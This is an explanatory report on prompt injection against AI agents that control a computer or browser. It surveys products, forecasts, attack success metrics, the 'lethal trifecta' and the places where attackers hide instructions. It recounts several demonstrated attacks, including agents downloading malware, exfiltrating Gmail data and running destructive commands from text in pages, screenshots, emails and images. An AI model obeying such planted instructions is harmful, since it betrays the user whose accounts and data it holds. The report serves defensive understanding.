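# Prompt injection against AI agents that control a computer: the predictions, the attack surface and the evidence

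## How AI agents operate a computer, and what prompt injection is

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes through a command line. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses each step, and ordinary software carries it out. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. A computer-use agent reads whatever appears on the screen, including web pages and emails that strangers wrote, and it can click, type and download files. On 22 October 2024, the AI company Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could run a desktop computer. Anthropic warned of prompt injection that day, and security researchers predicted that computer control would become a major route for it.

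### The screenshot-and-action loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot move a mouse itself. To let it operate a computer, a developer writes a program that sends the model screenshots and turns its written replies into clicks and keystrokes.

Anthropic published a demonstration of such a program along with the model. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes starting it with one command, which set up an Ubuntu 22.04 container on his Mac. The container is an isolated Linux system with its own desktop and software. Durner's *Anthropic Computer Use*, another early account, points out that this desktop is separate from the user's own. Anthropic's documentation for the release, *Computer use (beta)*, lists three tools: one for the screen, mouse and keyboard, one for editing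 files, and one for running commands in bash, the usual Linux command line.

1. The user writes a task, for example to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The program sends it to the model with a description of the tools.
2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, typically to take a screenshot first. The request is a short piece of structured text that names the tool and its settings.
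3. The program carries out the request inside the container and sends the result, here an image of the screen, back to the model as a new message.
4. The model works out from the image where to act and requests, say, a left click at a point 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. The program moves the pointer there and clicks.
5. Another screenshot shows the effect, and the model chooses again. The cycle ends when the model answers in plain text without requesting a tool, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

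Anthropic calls this repetition the "agent loop". The loop runs without user input, so nobody has to look at the screen between the first instruction and the final answer.

The fourth step required a new skill. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could describe a screenshot but could not reliably give the position of a button in it. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that the company trained Claude to count pixels from the edges of the image. The training used a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and the skill carried over to other software faster than the company's researchers had expected. The model still saw the screen as a series of screenshots and could miss a notification that appeared and disappeared between two of them.

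These first agents failed at most tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real operating systems, Claude completed 14.9% in October 2024, compared with 70 to 75% for people. Three months later the model in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reached 38.1%. Despite its low score, Claude could still do harm, because it could already fetch new software and run it. On the first day, Willison had it compile and run C programs and install a missing package from Ubuntu's software archive.

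The loop has changed little since, except in speed. Anthropic took computer use out of beta on 20 August 2026. Its current documentation, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 actions, and the model can now request several in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. This saves time, but the model may complete a whole operation before it sees the screen again. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want human approval for important actions to place the check before each action in the sequence.

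### Desktop agents, browser agents and agents with fixed tools

Many AI agents act through functions supplied by a developer instead of using a screen. One function might search a mailbox and another send a message, and the model fills in the details of each call. Text from a stranger can still mislead such an agent, but the agent can only do what the functions allow, and the developer knows in advance what each one does. If the sending function accepts only addresses inside the company, an instruction in an email can't make the agent use it to send a message to anyone outside.

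A desktop agent also has a short list of tools, but a developer can learn very little from that list about what the agent can do. A left click may close a dialog box or confirm a payment, depending on what lies under the pointer. The agent's powers depend on the programs installed, the accounts logged in and the network connections open on the machine. Agents are designed this way so that they can use software through the screen, as a clerk would. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* quotes a customer whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems that offer no programming interface.

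A browser agent is a computer-use agent confined to a web browser. It usually receives more than screenshots. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of links, buttons and fields that browsers also provide for screen readers. The tool attaches a reference to each element, so the model can click "the element with reference 2" without locating it in a screenshot. Where the outline is missing, as with games or embedded video, the model uses screenshots and coordinates instead.

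An agent confined to a browser normally has no command line, but many people have their email, bank and workplace accounts already open there. A browser agent in a user's everyday browser can therefore do more damage to that user than a desktop agent in an empty container. The significance of a successful attack in a test depends on which machine the agent controlled and whose accounts it could use.

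### The main products since October 2024

Companies have launched, renamed and withdrawn these agents quickly. The main ones are:

- **Claude computer use (Anthropic, 22 October 2024).** It began as a beta for developers. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage* reports that paying users of two Anthropic products, Cowork and Claude Code, received it as a research preview a few months before the full release to developers in August 2026.
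- **Operator (OpenAI, 23 January 2025).** This agent worked in a browser of its own and was open at first to subscribers of the Pro plan in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company folded it into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. That successor has gone too: the help page OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, for longer tasks, and to a cloud browser.
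- **Comet (Perplexity, 9 July 2025).** Comet is a complete web browser with an assistant that can act on pages.
- **Claude for Chrome (Anthropic, August 2025).** This is an extension to Google's browser, and so works among the user's own tabs and logins. In 2026 Anthropic also documents a browser extension through which Claude Code, its programming agent, can work in Chrome.
- **Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google, October 2025).** Google offered developers a model that works from screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes, mainly for use in a browser.
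- **ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI, 21 October 2025).** Atlas was a browser for Apple's macOS with an "agent mode" for paying customers. OpenAI shut it down on 9 August 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* describes its replacement, a ChatGPT desktop application with a built-in browser that also contains the programming agent Codex. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* adds that OpenAI offers a ChatGPT extension for Chrome.

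OpenAI has retired Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas within two years but kept their functions. Published attacks on these products are still evidence about the method, but they are weak evidence about the safety of the products that now do the same tasks.

### Prompt injection

The best-known early example did not involve an agent. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do something else. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained why it was a security problem. Developers were building products by writing an instruction, such as "translate the following into French", and appending the customer's text. The model received both as one string, so a customer who wrote an instruction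 instead of ordinary text could take over the product.

Willison popularized the name "prompt injection", but Willison (2025) credits an earlier use, on 13 May 2022, to the Twitter user @himbodhisattva. Ten days before that tweet, the security company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

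Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, so a visitor can type a "username" that ends the query and adds a command to delete a table. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the username separately so that the database never treats the username as a command.

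Willison at first hoped for something similar, a model that takes instructions through one input and data through another. One of OpenAI's models already had two such inputs, but attackers could still inject instructions through the data input. By April 2023 he had concluded that separating the two was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how language models now work.

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes each next token from everything before it. That sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page. Developers label the parts to show where the user's message begins or which passage came from a tool, but the labels are themselves part of the input. A database's parser follows a fixed rule about what counts as a command, whereas a model has learned from examples to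 give more weight to some passages than to others. Training can make the model much more likely to respect the labels, but it does not give the model a rule that holds for every possible text.

Screenshots pass through the same channel. The model converts each image into a form it can process alongside text, and it can read the words in the picture, which makes it useful as an agent. In Anthropic's interface, the program returns each screenshot in a "user" message, labeled as a tool result. The user's request and a stranger's web page therefore reach the model in the same type of message, and the label distinguishes them.

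Having the agent ignore every instruction on the screen would also fail, because many tasks depend on following instructions such as "click here to continue" or "enter the date in this format". A user may even ask the agent to install a program by following the steps on a website. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions serve what the user wanted and reject the rest, and it can judge wrongly. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist injected instructions and added classifiers, separate systems that scan screenshots for them. It still tells developers that Claude sometimes follows commands in content that conflict with the developers' own instructions.

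### Indirect prompt injection

In Goodside's example, the attacker typed the text. This is direct prompt injection, and in a chatbot the damage is often limited to the attacker's own conversation. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, the version that matters for agents. The attacker puts instructions into content such as a web page, an email or a file, and never communicates with the model directly. The victim is a user whose innocent request will probably lead the model to read that content.

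Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Bing Chat (Microsoft's search assistant), code-completion programs, and applications they built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and they found that instructions on that page affected it even when the user could not see them. They compared processing such content to running a stranger's code. In some cases the attacker only had to give the model a goal, and the model determined how to persuade the user or which searches to make.

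Most of the harm they expected from 2023 systems depended on the user doing something, such as believing a false summary or clicking on a fraudulent link. They also foresaw that the risk would grow as models gained the power to act with little supervision. A computer-use agent has that power and can click on the link itself, without a person who might have hesitated.

### Attack success rate

The demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues were qualitative. They established that indirect prompt injection was possible and left open how often it works. Later studies mostly answer that with an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal:

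attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Studies calculate attack success rates differently. One study counts an attack as successful when the agent starts to obey, another only when the stolen file has reached the attacker. Studies also differ in which runs they include in the denominator, which is easier to overlook. Suppose researchers run an agent 200 times. It never opens the poisoned page in 80 of the runs, and the attack works in 12. The success rate is 6% of all runs, or 10% of the runs in which the agent encountered the attack. The first figure measures the risk of the whole task, and the second how well the model resists the attack. Failing to find the page can lower the first figure even if the model is no better at resisting attacks.

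Repeated attempts make a larger difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1% per attempt, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts and about 63% for a hundred. Two studies of the same agent can therefore report success rates of 1% and 63% if one counts single attempts and the other counts a scenario as lost after any success in a hundred attempts. Real attempts are seldom independent, and an attacker who revises the text after each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

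The success rate also depends on which attacks are tested. Texts that have already worked on other models will succeed more often than first drafts.

Some published results omit the number of attempted attacks. When it launched Operator, OpenAI wrote that its model had recognised all but one of the prompt injections in an early internal red-teaming session, in which authorised testers attacked the system to find its weaknesses. The announcement does not give the total. One miss in ten would mean that the agent was easy to take over, while one in a thousand would be a good result for a single session, though still a risk for a product that reads millions of pages.

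## What researchers predicted, and the argument behind it

The first warnings about Claude's ability to control a computer came the week the feature was released. They were based on existing knowledge of prompt injection and, by the end of the week, on one demonstration. More definite forecasts followed in 2025.

### The warnings of October 2024

Anthropic released the product with its own warning, which Willison quoted the same day: "In some circumstances, Claude will follow commands found in content", even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions. In its announcement, Anthropic described the danger as a possibility, because a model that reads screenshots from an internet-connected computer may come across injected text.

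Anthropic also gave safety as a reason to release early. It judged that the new model needed only "AI Safety Level 2" safeguards; it reserved higher levels for models that pose catastrophic risks. It preferred to deal with the problems of computer control before its models became more dangerous.

Willison saw "very obvious safety and security concerns" in the release but did not say how often attacks would happen. TechTalks' *Claude can now control your computer* described how an injection could send the model to a malicious website to download malware, or make it read local files and send them to a stranger. On 24 October, the technology news site The Register reported that Rachel Tobac, a specialist in social engineering, was concerned that automation could scale up attacks.

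In Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger called the feature "obviously very dangerous because of prompt injection". He had built a web page that led Claude to download and run a program, which connected the computer to his command-and-control server, the kind attackers use to send orders to compromised computers. Rehberger blamed a "fundamental design problem" in current applications and agents that use language models, and noted that Anthropic had been open about it. Willison (2024) linked to the demonstration on 25 October and wrote that it should surprise nobody who had been paying attention.

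All five were warnings that an attack could happen. Rehberger demonstrated one on a machine he had set up, using a page he had written. None of the five included an estimate of how many criminals would try such an attack, or when.

### The forecasts that followed

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* reported that text on a web page could take over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Both work for Brave, a browser company that was developing a similar agent. In a commentary also titled *Agentic Browser Security*, Willison (2025) wrote that he strongly expected the whole concept of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome a day later, and Willison (2025) repeated the judgement in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, while acknowledging strong demand for such products. His forecast is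 about whether a safe browser agent is possible, so it could prove correct even if criminals never attacked one.

On 22 October 2025, the day after OpenAI launched Atlas, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, predicted that adversaries would "spend significant time and resources" on making prompt injection work against ChatGPT's agent. He called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes his post at length.

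OpenAI repeated the forecast on 7 November in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), where it also said that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI was promoting a browser agent at the time and had little reason to exaggerate the danger, so its admissions deserve more weight than similar statements from companies that sell protection. However, OpenAI was predicting that attackers would make an effort, and that effort may fail.

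On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He based his forecast on the history of SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. That attack peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. A decade of break-ins and data leaks then led to safer defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. Companies are now adding generative AI to most of their applications, and if they design them without considering prompt injection, David C wrote, "a similar wave of breaches may follow". His forecast covers all applications that use a language model, including those that cannot operate a screen.

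Menlo Security's *Predictions for 2026* described the real-world impact of prompt injection as limited so far and predicted that this would change significantly in 2026. Menlo sells security products, so it benefits from concern about such attacks. Its forecast also covered agents with access to company data in general, for example in OneDrive or Salesforce, rather than specifically agents that control a computer.

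Of these statements, only those by Willison in August 2025, OpenAI, David C and Menlo Security are forecasts, and only Menlo Security gave a date by which it expected harm to have grown. None of them explicitly predicted that computer control will become a major route for prompt injection. That prediction is an inference from the reasons they gave.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, their reasons make an argument with six premises:

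1. Agents read what strangers write.
2. Models sometimes obey what they read.
3. Agents hold the user's access.
4. One planted text can reach many agents.
5. As more people use agents, attackers have more reason to target them.
6. No complete fix exists.

An agent can't do its job without reading strangers' text, and an attacker can choose pages that the agent is bound to visit, as *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), a study of attacks on computer-use agents, points out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an agent that reads untrusted content "will eventually encounter" instructions from someone other than its operator. Even if that is true, it may matter little to any one user. If one session in 100,000 contained an injection, a figure chosen only for illustration, someone who starts ten sessions a day would wait about 27 years on average for the first.

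Models obey some of these instructions because the instructions resemble the legitimate ones that many tasks involve. According to *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), an agent is especially likely to accept them when they appear in a tooltip or a comment thread. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

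The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. For a browser agent, that includes the accounts the user is logged in to. Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques from that work that could extract private information from a user's Gmail through the browser's assistant.

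This danger will persist because there is no complete fix. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. OpenAI sells these agents and the NCSC advises the public about their risks, but they agree on this premise.

Exposure, obedience, access and the lack of a fix together establish that prompt injection can seriously harm an agent's user and will remain possible. This would be true even if there were only three attacks a year. Calling the threat "major" therefore also depends on the other two premises, about reach and motive.

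An attacker could plausibly reach many agents at once, because one comment on a popular forum is visible to every agent that opens the thread. Many of those agents run the same model, so a text that deceives one has a good chance of deceiving the rest. People's reactions to the same fraudulent email vary much more. But the agents' uniformity also helps the defender. Stuckey wrote that OpenAI had made it a priority to identify and block attack campaigns quickly, and Willison agreed that a successful new attack should work only briefly against a company that can monitor all its users. An attack that reaches many agents may therefore stop working within days.

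The argument for motive relies on history. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge, an ethical hacker who runs an agent-security company, compares the present to the early web, when SQL injection was everywhere and companies adopted the technology faster than they secured it. David C dates the peak of SQL injection to more than a decade after it was first described, which fits the comparison. If prompt injection follows the same course, a low number of attacks in the first few years is weak evidence about what comes later.

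The comparison also makes the prediction hard to refute, because supporters can explain any year without many attacks by saying that too few people use agents yet. To make the prediction testable, they would have to state in advance how many users are enough to attract attackers, and none of the forecasts above does so.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent's access to private data doesn't by itself allow an attacker to steal anything. In June 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described the combination of abilities that does:

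- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which includes any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data to the attacker

To steal data, the attacker puts an instruction in untrusted content that the agent reads. The model follows it, using its own access to collect the private data and the outside connection to send it out. The developer meant the agent to be able to do each of these things, so no part of the software has to malfunction. The theft fails if any one of the abilities is missing, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data out.

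An email assistant can easily have all of them, because anyone can write to it, the mailbox is private and the assistant can send messages. Willison described the ways to get data out of most systems as "almost limitless". For example, a program that fetches a web page or an image can put stolen text in the address it requests, and the attacker can then read the text in the server's logs.

Willison listed 14 products in which he had seen this kind of data theft demonstrated, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. The companies promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route the data left by. That is much harder to do for a browser agent, because its job is to open web pages and fill in forms, and both can send data out. Someone who builds an agent from a few fixed tools can leave out one part of the trifecta, but an agent in the user's own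 logged-in browser has all three from the start.

The trifecta tests only for data theft, not for every attack. Rehberger's demonstration required no private data, because the goal was to control the machine. An agent that deletes files or transfers money on a stranger's orders also does harm without leaking anything. A developer who removes one of the three abilities has dealt with data theft but still has to consider sabotage and fraud.

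### Expected harm as a product

A simple product shows how the premises combine. For a given period, such as a year:

expected harm = agent sessions × chance of meeting an injection × chance of obeying × harm per success

The chance of obeying is the attack success rate among sessions where the agent encounters an injection. Harm per success is an average over very different events. OpenAI's examples range from an agent that recommends the wrong apartment to one that sends a stranger the user's bank statements. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes content that only biases an agent's answer from content that triggers actions or exposes sensitive information.

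The figures below are invented and show only how the product behaves. Each row assumes a billion sessions a year and an average loss of $500 per successful attack.

| Case | Chance of meeting an injection | Chance of obeying | Successful attacks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 200 | $100,000 |
| Model resists ten times better | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 20 | $10,000 |
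| Same better model, a hundred times more injections | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the last row, the model is ten times more resistant than at the start, but the harm is still ten times greater. Laboratory tests measure how likely a model is to obey an attack, but they can't measure how often its users will encounter one. The warnings of October 2024 didn't address that frequency either.

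The factors also influence one another. Attackers have more reason to plant injections when agents are common and have valuable access, so doubling the number of sessions could more than double the harm. Better resistance could reduce harm by more than the table shows, because some attackers would give up. The average also doesn't distinguish rare disasters from frequent small losses, since one theft of $10 million would do as much damage as 20,000 thefts of $500.

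Whether computer control is a *major* route for prompt injection depends on its share of the total harm. Estimating that share means working out the product separately for computer-use agents, programming agents, email assistants and the rest, then comparing the results. If harm from computer control rose every year but most of the damage came through other agents, the researchers would have been right to warn about it, but their prediction would still be wrong.

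### Reasons to expect less harm

People who expect less trouble can challenge each factor in the product. Some argue that sandboxes and supervision will limit the harm from each successful attack. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program or agent can reach. An attacker who takes over an agent in an empty container with restricted network access gains little. The critics largely accept this. In August 2026, Willison (2026) agreed with Rehberger that running agents in a sandbox is the only safe option when they might attract a deliberate attack.

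Supervision is meant to protect users who need an agent to work in their own accounts. OpenAI gave Atlas a logged-out mode, a confirmation request before steps such as a purchase, and a "Watch Mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user leaves the tab. Stuckey recommended the logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

In a quick trial in the product's first days, Willison used Watch Mode on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent carried on after he switched to another application. He also objects more broadly that these features leave security decisions to users, who he thinks can't reasonably judge the risks. Stuckey had compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, which he said people learned to handle through responsible habits. Willison doubted that average users ever learned to avoid viruses, and he attributed phones' better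 record to their tight limits on what software can do. If he is right, containment will depend much more on isolation than on attentive users, but isolation removes the access to accounts that makes a browser agent attractive.

OpenAI expects training to make its browser agent less likely to obey injected instructions. It built an automated attacker from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The attacker drafts an injection and submits it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act if it read the text. The attacker revises the injection several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked. The company believes it can stay ahead of outside attackers because it has more computing power and can read the agent's reasoning, which it does not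 show to users.

Critics doubt that this is enough. mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a reply to Stuckey with the same title as Willison's, argues that more training and long lists of bad prompts won't help. Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. When Anthropic reported that its safeguards had reduced the success rate of attacks against Claude for Chrome to 11.2%, he called that "a catastrophic failure rate".

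OpenAI and Willison disagree partly because they are considering the risk to different users. OpenAI wants to reduce total harm across all its users, so a tenfold drop in obedience is valuable to it. Willison is concerned with a user whom an attacker has singled out. If the attacker can try hundreds of times, a success rate of 1% per attempt leaves that user with very little protection. Training can therefore help most users without making the product safe for a company executive or a journalist. The effect on all users matters more as evidence about whether computer control will become a major route of attack.

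Attackers may also have easier options, which would keep injections rare. A phishing email, which tricks a person into giving up a password or opening a malicious file, can work on anyone with a mailbox. A prompt injection succeeds only if the victim uses an agent, the agent reads the text and the model follows its instructions. David C adds that attackers will probably have to refine their text through failed attempts, which developers can look for in their logs. OpenAI observed in November 2025 that few attackers had adopted the technique. That fits this view, but it fits the argument from history equally well, because Atlas was then less than three weeks old. Attackers can also combine the two methods, since adding an injection for the agent to a fraudulent email takes almost no extra effort.

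Finally, other kinds of agent may be better targets than computer-use agents. Programming agents often have a command line and run on the computers of developers, whose credentials can give access to a whole company's systems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Maloyan and colleagues that 50 to 80% of attacks on programming agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot succeeded. The survey also describes a flaw in Copilot that let text in a project's files make it run an attacker's commands. Only one of the 14 products on Willison's list, Operator, was a computer-use agent, although few such agents existed in the period the list covers.

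Computer control could also be temporary. TechTalks suggested in 2024 that developers would use the screen to try out an idea and then move to programming interfaces, which are more reliable. Attackers would then target those interfaces.

The boundary between these kinds of agent has since become less clear, because Claude Code can now work in Chrome and OpenAI's desktop application combines a browser with Codex. Attacks on such agents can still be distinguished by their route. An attack came through computer control if the agent read the instruction on a web page it opened in its browser, but not if the instruction was in a project file and took over the agent through its command line.

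## Where an attacker can put instructions that the agent will read

An attacker first needs an injection point, which is a part of a page, message, file or image that the attacker can write to and the agent will read. Injection points are easy to find because many websites publish text by people who don't own the site, and most mailboxes accept messages from strangers.

*Exploiting Computer Control Agents (CCAs)*, a red-teaming report on Anthropic's computer use, was an early attempt to classify the places where an attacker can put instructions. (Its printed date, February 2024, must be wrong, because it cites a paper from January 2025.) It sorts these injection points into websites, files and desktop applications such as email programs. It also separates targeted attacks, in which the attacker writes to one particular agent, from general ones, in which the attacker leaves text in a public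 place for any agent to read. It lists seven techniques for the injected text, including encoding a command to disguise it, spreading an attack over several pages, and imitating a system message.

The testers tried more than 100 scenarios and counted any departure from the user's task as a success. Many attempts failed because the agent could not scroll or handle a pop-up. Successful attacks were often plain instructions that seemed to belong to the task. An agent debugging software was more likely to run a harmful command than one summarising a website. A page of installation instructions is therefore a better place for such an attack than a news article.

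The main channels are:

| Channel | Who can write to it | Would a person see it? | Which agents take it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible page text | The site's owner, or an intruder | Yes | All that open the page |
| Comments and reviews | Usually anyone with an account | Yes, after scrolling far enough | All that open the page |
| Advertisements | Anyone who pays for one | Yes | Most that open the page |
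| Pop-ups | The site's owner or an advertiser | Yes | Most that open the page |
| Text inside images | Whoever supplies the image | Yes | Agents that use screenshots or open image files |
| Text too faint to notice | Whoever supplies the image or sets the page's colours | Rarely | Agents that use screenshots; also agents that read page code, if the words are not part of an image |
| Hidden HTML and metadata | The site's owner, sometimes a contributor | No | Agents that read page code, and some that read an accessibility tree |
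| Emails and chats | Anyone who can contact the user | Yes, unless the sender hides it | Agents with access to the user's accounts |
| Shared documents | Anyone who can edit or share one | Usually | Agents with access to the user's accounts |
| Downloaded files | The file's author | Only on opening the file | Desktop agents, and browser agents that open files |
| Instruction files | Anyone who can change the project folder | Only on opening the file | Programming agents, and desktop agents with file access |

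### Text in plain view

Attackers don't have to hide their text, since the user may not be watching the agent's screen. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes a test of Fellou, a browser with a built-in agent. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible page text as trusted. The attack only required the user to ask Fellou to go to the attacker's site, because the browser then sent the page's text to the model.

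*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 38,675 web pages containing injections by where the injection appeared. Most of the injections came from real pages that a browser agent had read in the previous year. On 86% of the pages, the injection was in an ordinary paragraph, a user's post, a shared document or a message. However, the researchers kept only injections that appeared in every version of a page, including a screenshot, and moved some so that they would, so the count can't show how common hidden injections are.

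An attacker can use comments and reviews to reach an agent through a site the user already trusts. In one of the taxonomy's scenarios, the user asked for help setting up a computer using advice from a Reddit thread. A link in a comment led the agent to a page whose instructions gave the attacker remote access to the machine. Restricting the agent to well-known sites would not have blocked that comment, because Reddit publishes what its users write.

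Advertisements cost money, and an advertising network may reject them, but the attacker can choose sites that agents are likely to visit. In another scenario, a user asked an agent for the price of a product in an online shop. An advertisement on the page claimed that the shop's website was out of date and gave a new address, which led to further instructions for the agent.

A pop-up often covers part of the page, so the agent has to deal with it before continuing. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for computer-use agents, placed instructions in pop-up advertisements on copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News. In its email and chat tests, it placed them in the messages.

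### Text that people overlook

An image can contain written instructions. The taxonomy's testers put a black image with instructions written on it into a folder of dog photographs and asked the agent to process the folder. The agent ran a destructive command. Anyone looking through the folder would have noticed the odd image, but the user had left that work to the agent.

Chaikin, a researcher at Brave, found that instructions in faint light-blue text on a yellow background, almost invisible to a person, could still reach the model in Perplexity's Comet browser. When the user took a screenshot of the page and asked a question about it, Comet extracted the text from the image and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. Chaikin and a colleague, Sahib, suspected that Comet used text-recognition software, but could not confirm this because the browser's code is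 not public.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity, its competitor, on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. Brave's post shows that the attack was possible but gives no success rate. In Comet the user had to take the screenshot, but a desktop agent takes one after almost every action, so the same text could reach it without the user's help.

A web page can also contain text that never appears on the screen. Its HTML, the code a browser uses to draw the page, may include developers' comments, metadata for search engines and elements set not to display. To check whether people could see the injections it had found, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* loaded each page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds and inspected the element that held the text. Site owners had several ways to hide text, such as shrinking it to almost nothing, matching its colour to the background or covering it with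 another element. The study also looked for injections in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. An agent that only looks at the screen does not receive these headers.

Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against instructions placed in hidden form fields, page addresses and tab titles. Addresses and tab titles are on the screen, but people rarely read them in full.

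### Screenshots, page code and accessibility trees

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) sorts web agents by whether they work mainly from screenshots, page code, or the accessibility tree (a text outline of the page). The type of input determines which hidden text reaches the model.

A screenshot contains only what the browser has drawn, so it leaves out HTML comments, metadata and hidden form fields. An agent that receives the full page code gets all of these. Browsers normally leave comments and elements set not to display out of the accessibility tree, but they include white text on a white background and the image descriptions written for blind users. Developers can filter the tree further. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), a text-based agent received only visible, clickable elements, though an attacker could still write an instruction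 on a visible link.

An agent that works only from screenshots can still read an attacker's instructions, because reviews, advertisements and pop-ups all appear in them. Attackers can also put instructions in an image, where a filter that searches the page's code for suspicious phrases won't find them. An agent that reads only the code or the tree misses text in images but may read text that is hidden on the page. Products that combine these formats, such as Anthropic's browser tool, are exposed to both kinds of text.

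Developers also choose a format for reasons unrelated to security. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of an accessibility tree, so the tree takes less computation to process. But *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that more capable models completed more tasks with HTML than with the tree, while weaker models often did worse. As models improve, developers may therefore give them more page code, including more text that users can't see.

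One small experiment suggests that adding screenshots makes little difference when the injected text is already in the tree. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) attacked an agent on a copy of a calendar site. The attack succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 with screenshots added, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence is weak because the experiment used one model and one site, and the agent completed only about a tenth of its ordinary tasks. The experiment also didn't test an agent that used screenshots alone.

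Format has a clearer effect on whether a model recognises an injection. Chen and colleagues gave models the same attacked pages as HTML, as simplified text and as an accessibility tree, and asked whether each contained an attack. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, caught 74% of the attacks in its best format, and 88% when flagging an attack in any of the three formats counted as detecting it. With screenshots, one model performed almost as well and another performed far worse. However, models in the same study often obeyed injections that they had correctly identified in a separate test.

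### Messages, documents and files

An attacker can use email to target a specific person. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests, and one email in the inbox, apparently from a company offering its services, contains hidden instructions. An HTML email can hide text in much the same way as a web page. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, researchers at the Black Hat security conference in 2026 disclosed a group of flaws called PleaseFix in five browsers with agents. In Claude in Chrome, a single request to summarise an inbox let an attacker obtain the victim's Gmail data and have the agent share the victim's Google Drive.

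OpenAI also lists calendar invitations and email attachments among the places where an agent may find a stranger's instructions. A bank statement can contain them too. In one scenario in *Exploiting Computer Control Agents (CCAs)*, the attacker sent money to an organisation whose agent checked its transactions. Text attached to the payment directed the agent to an outside website.

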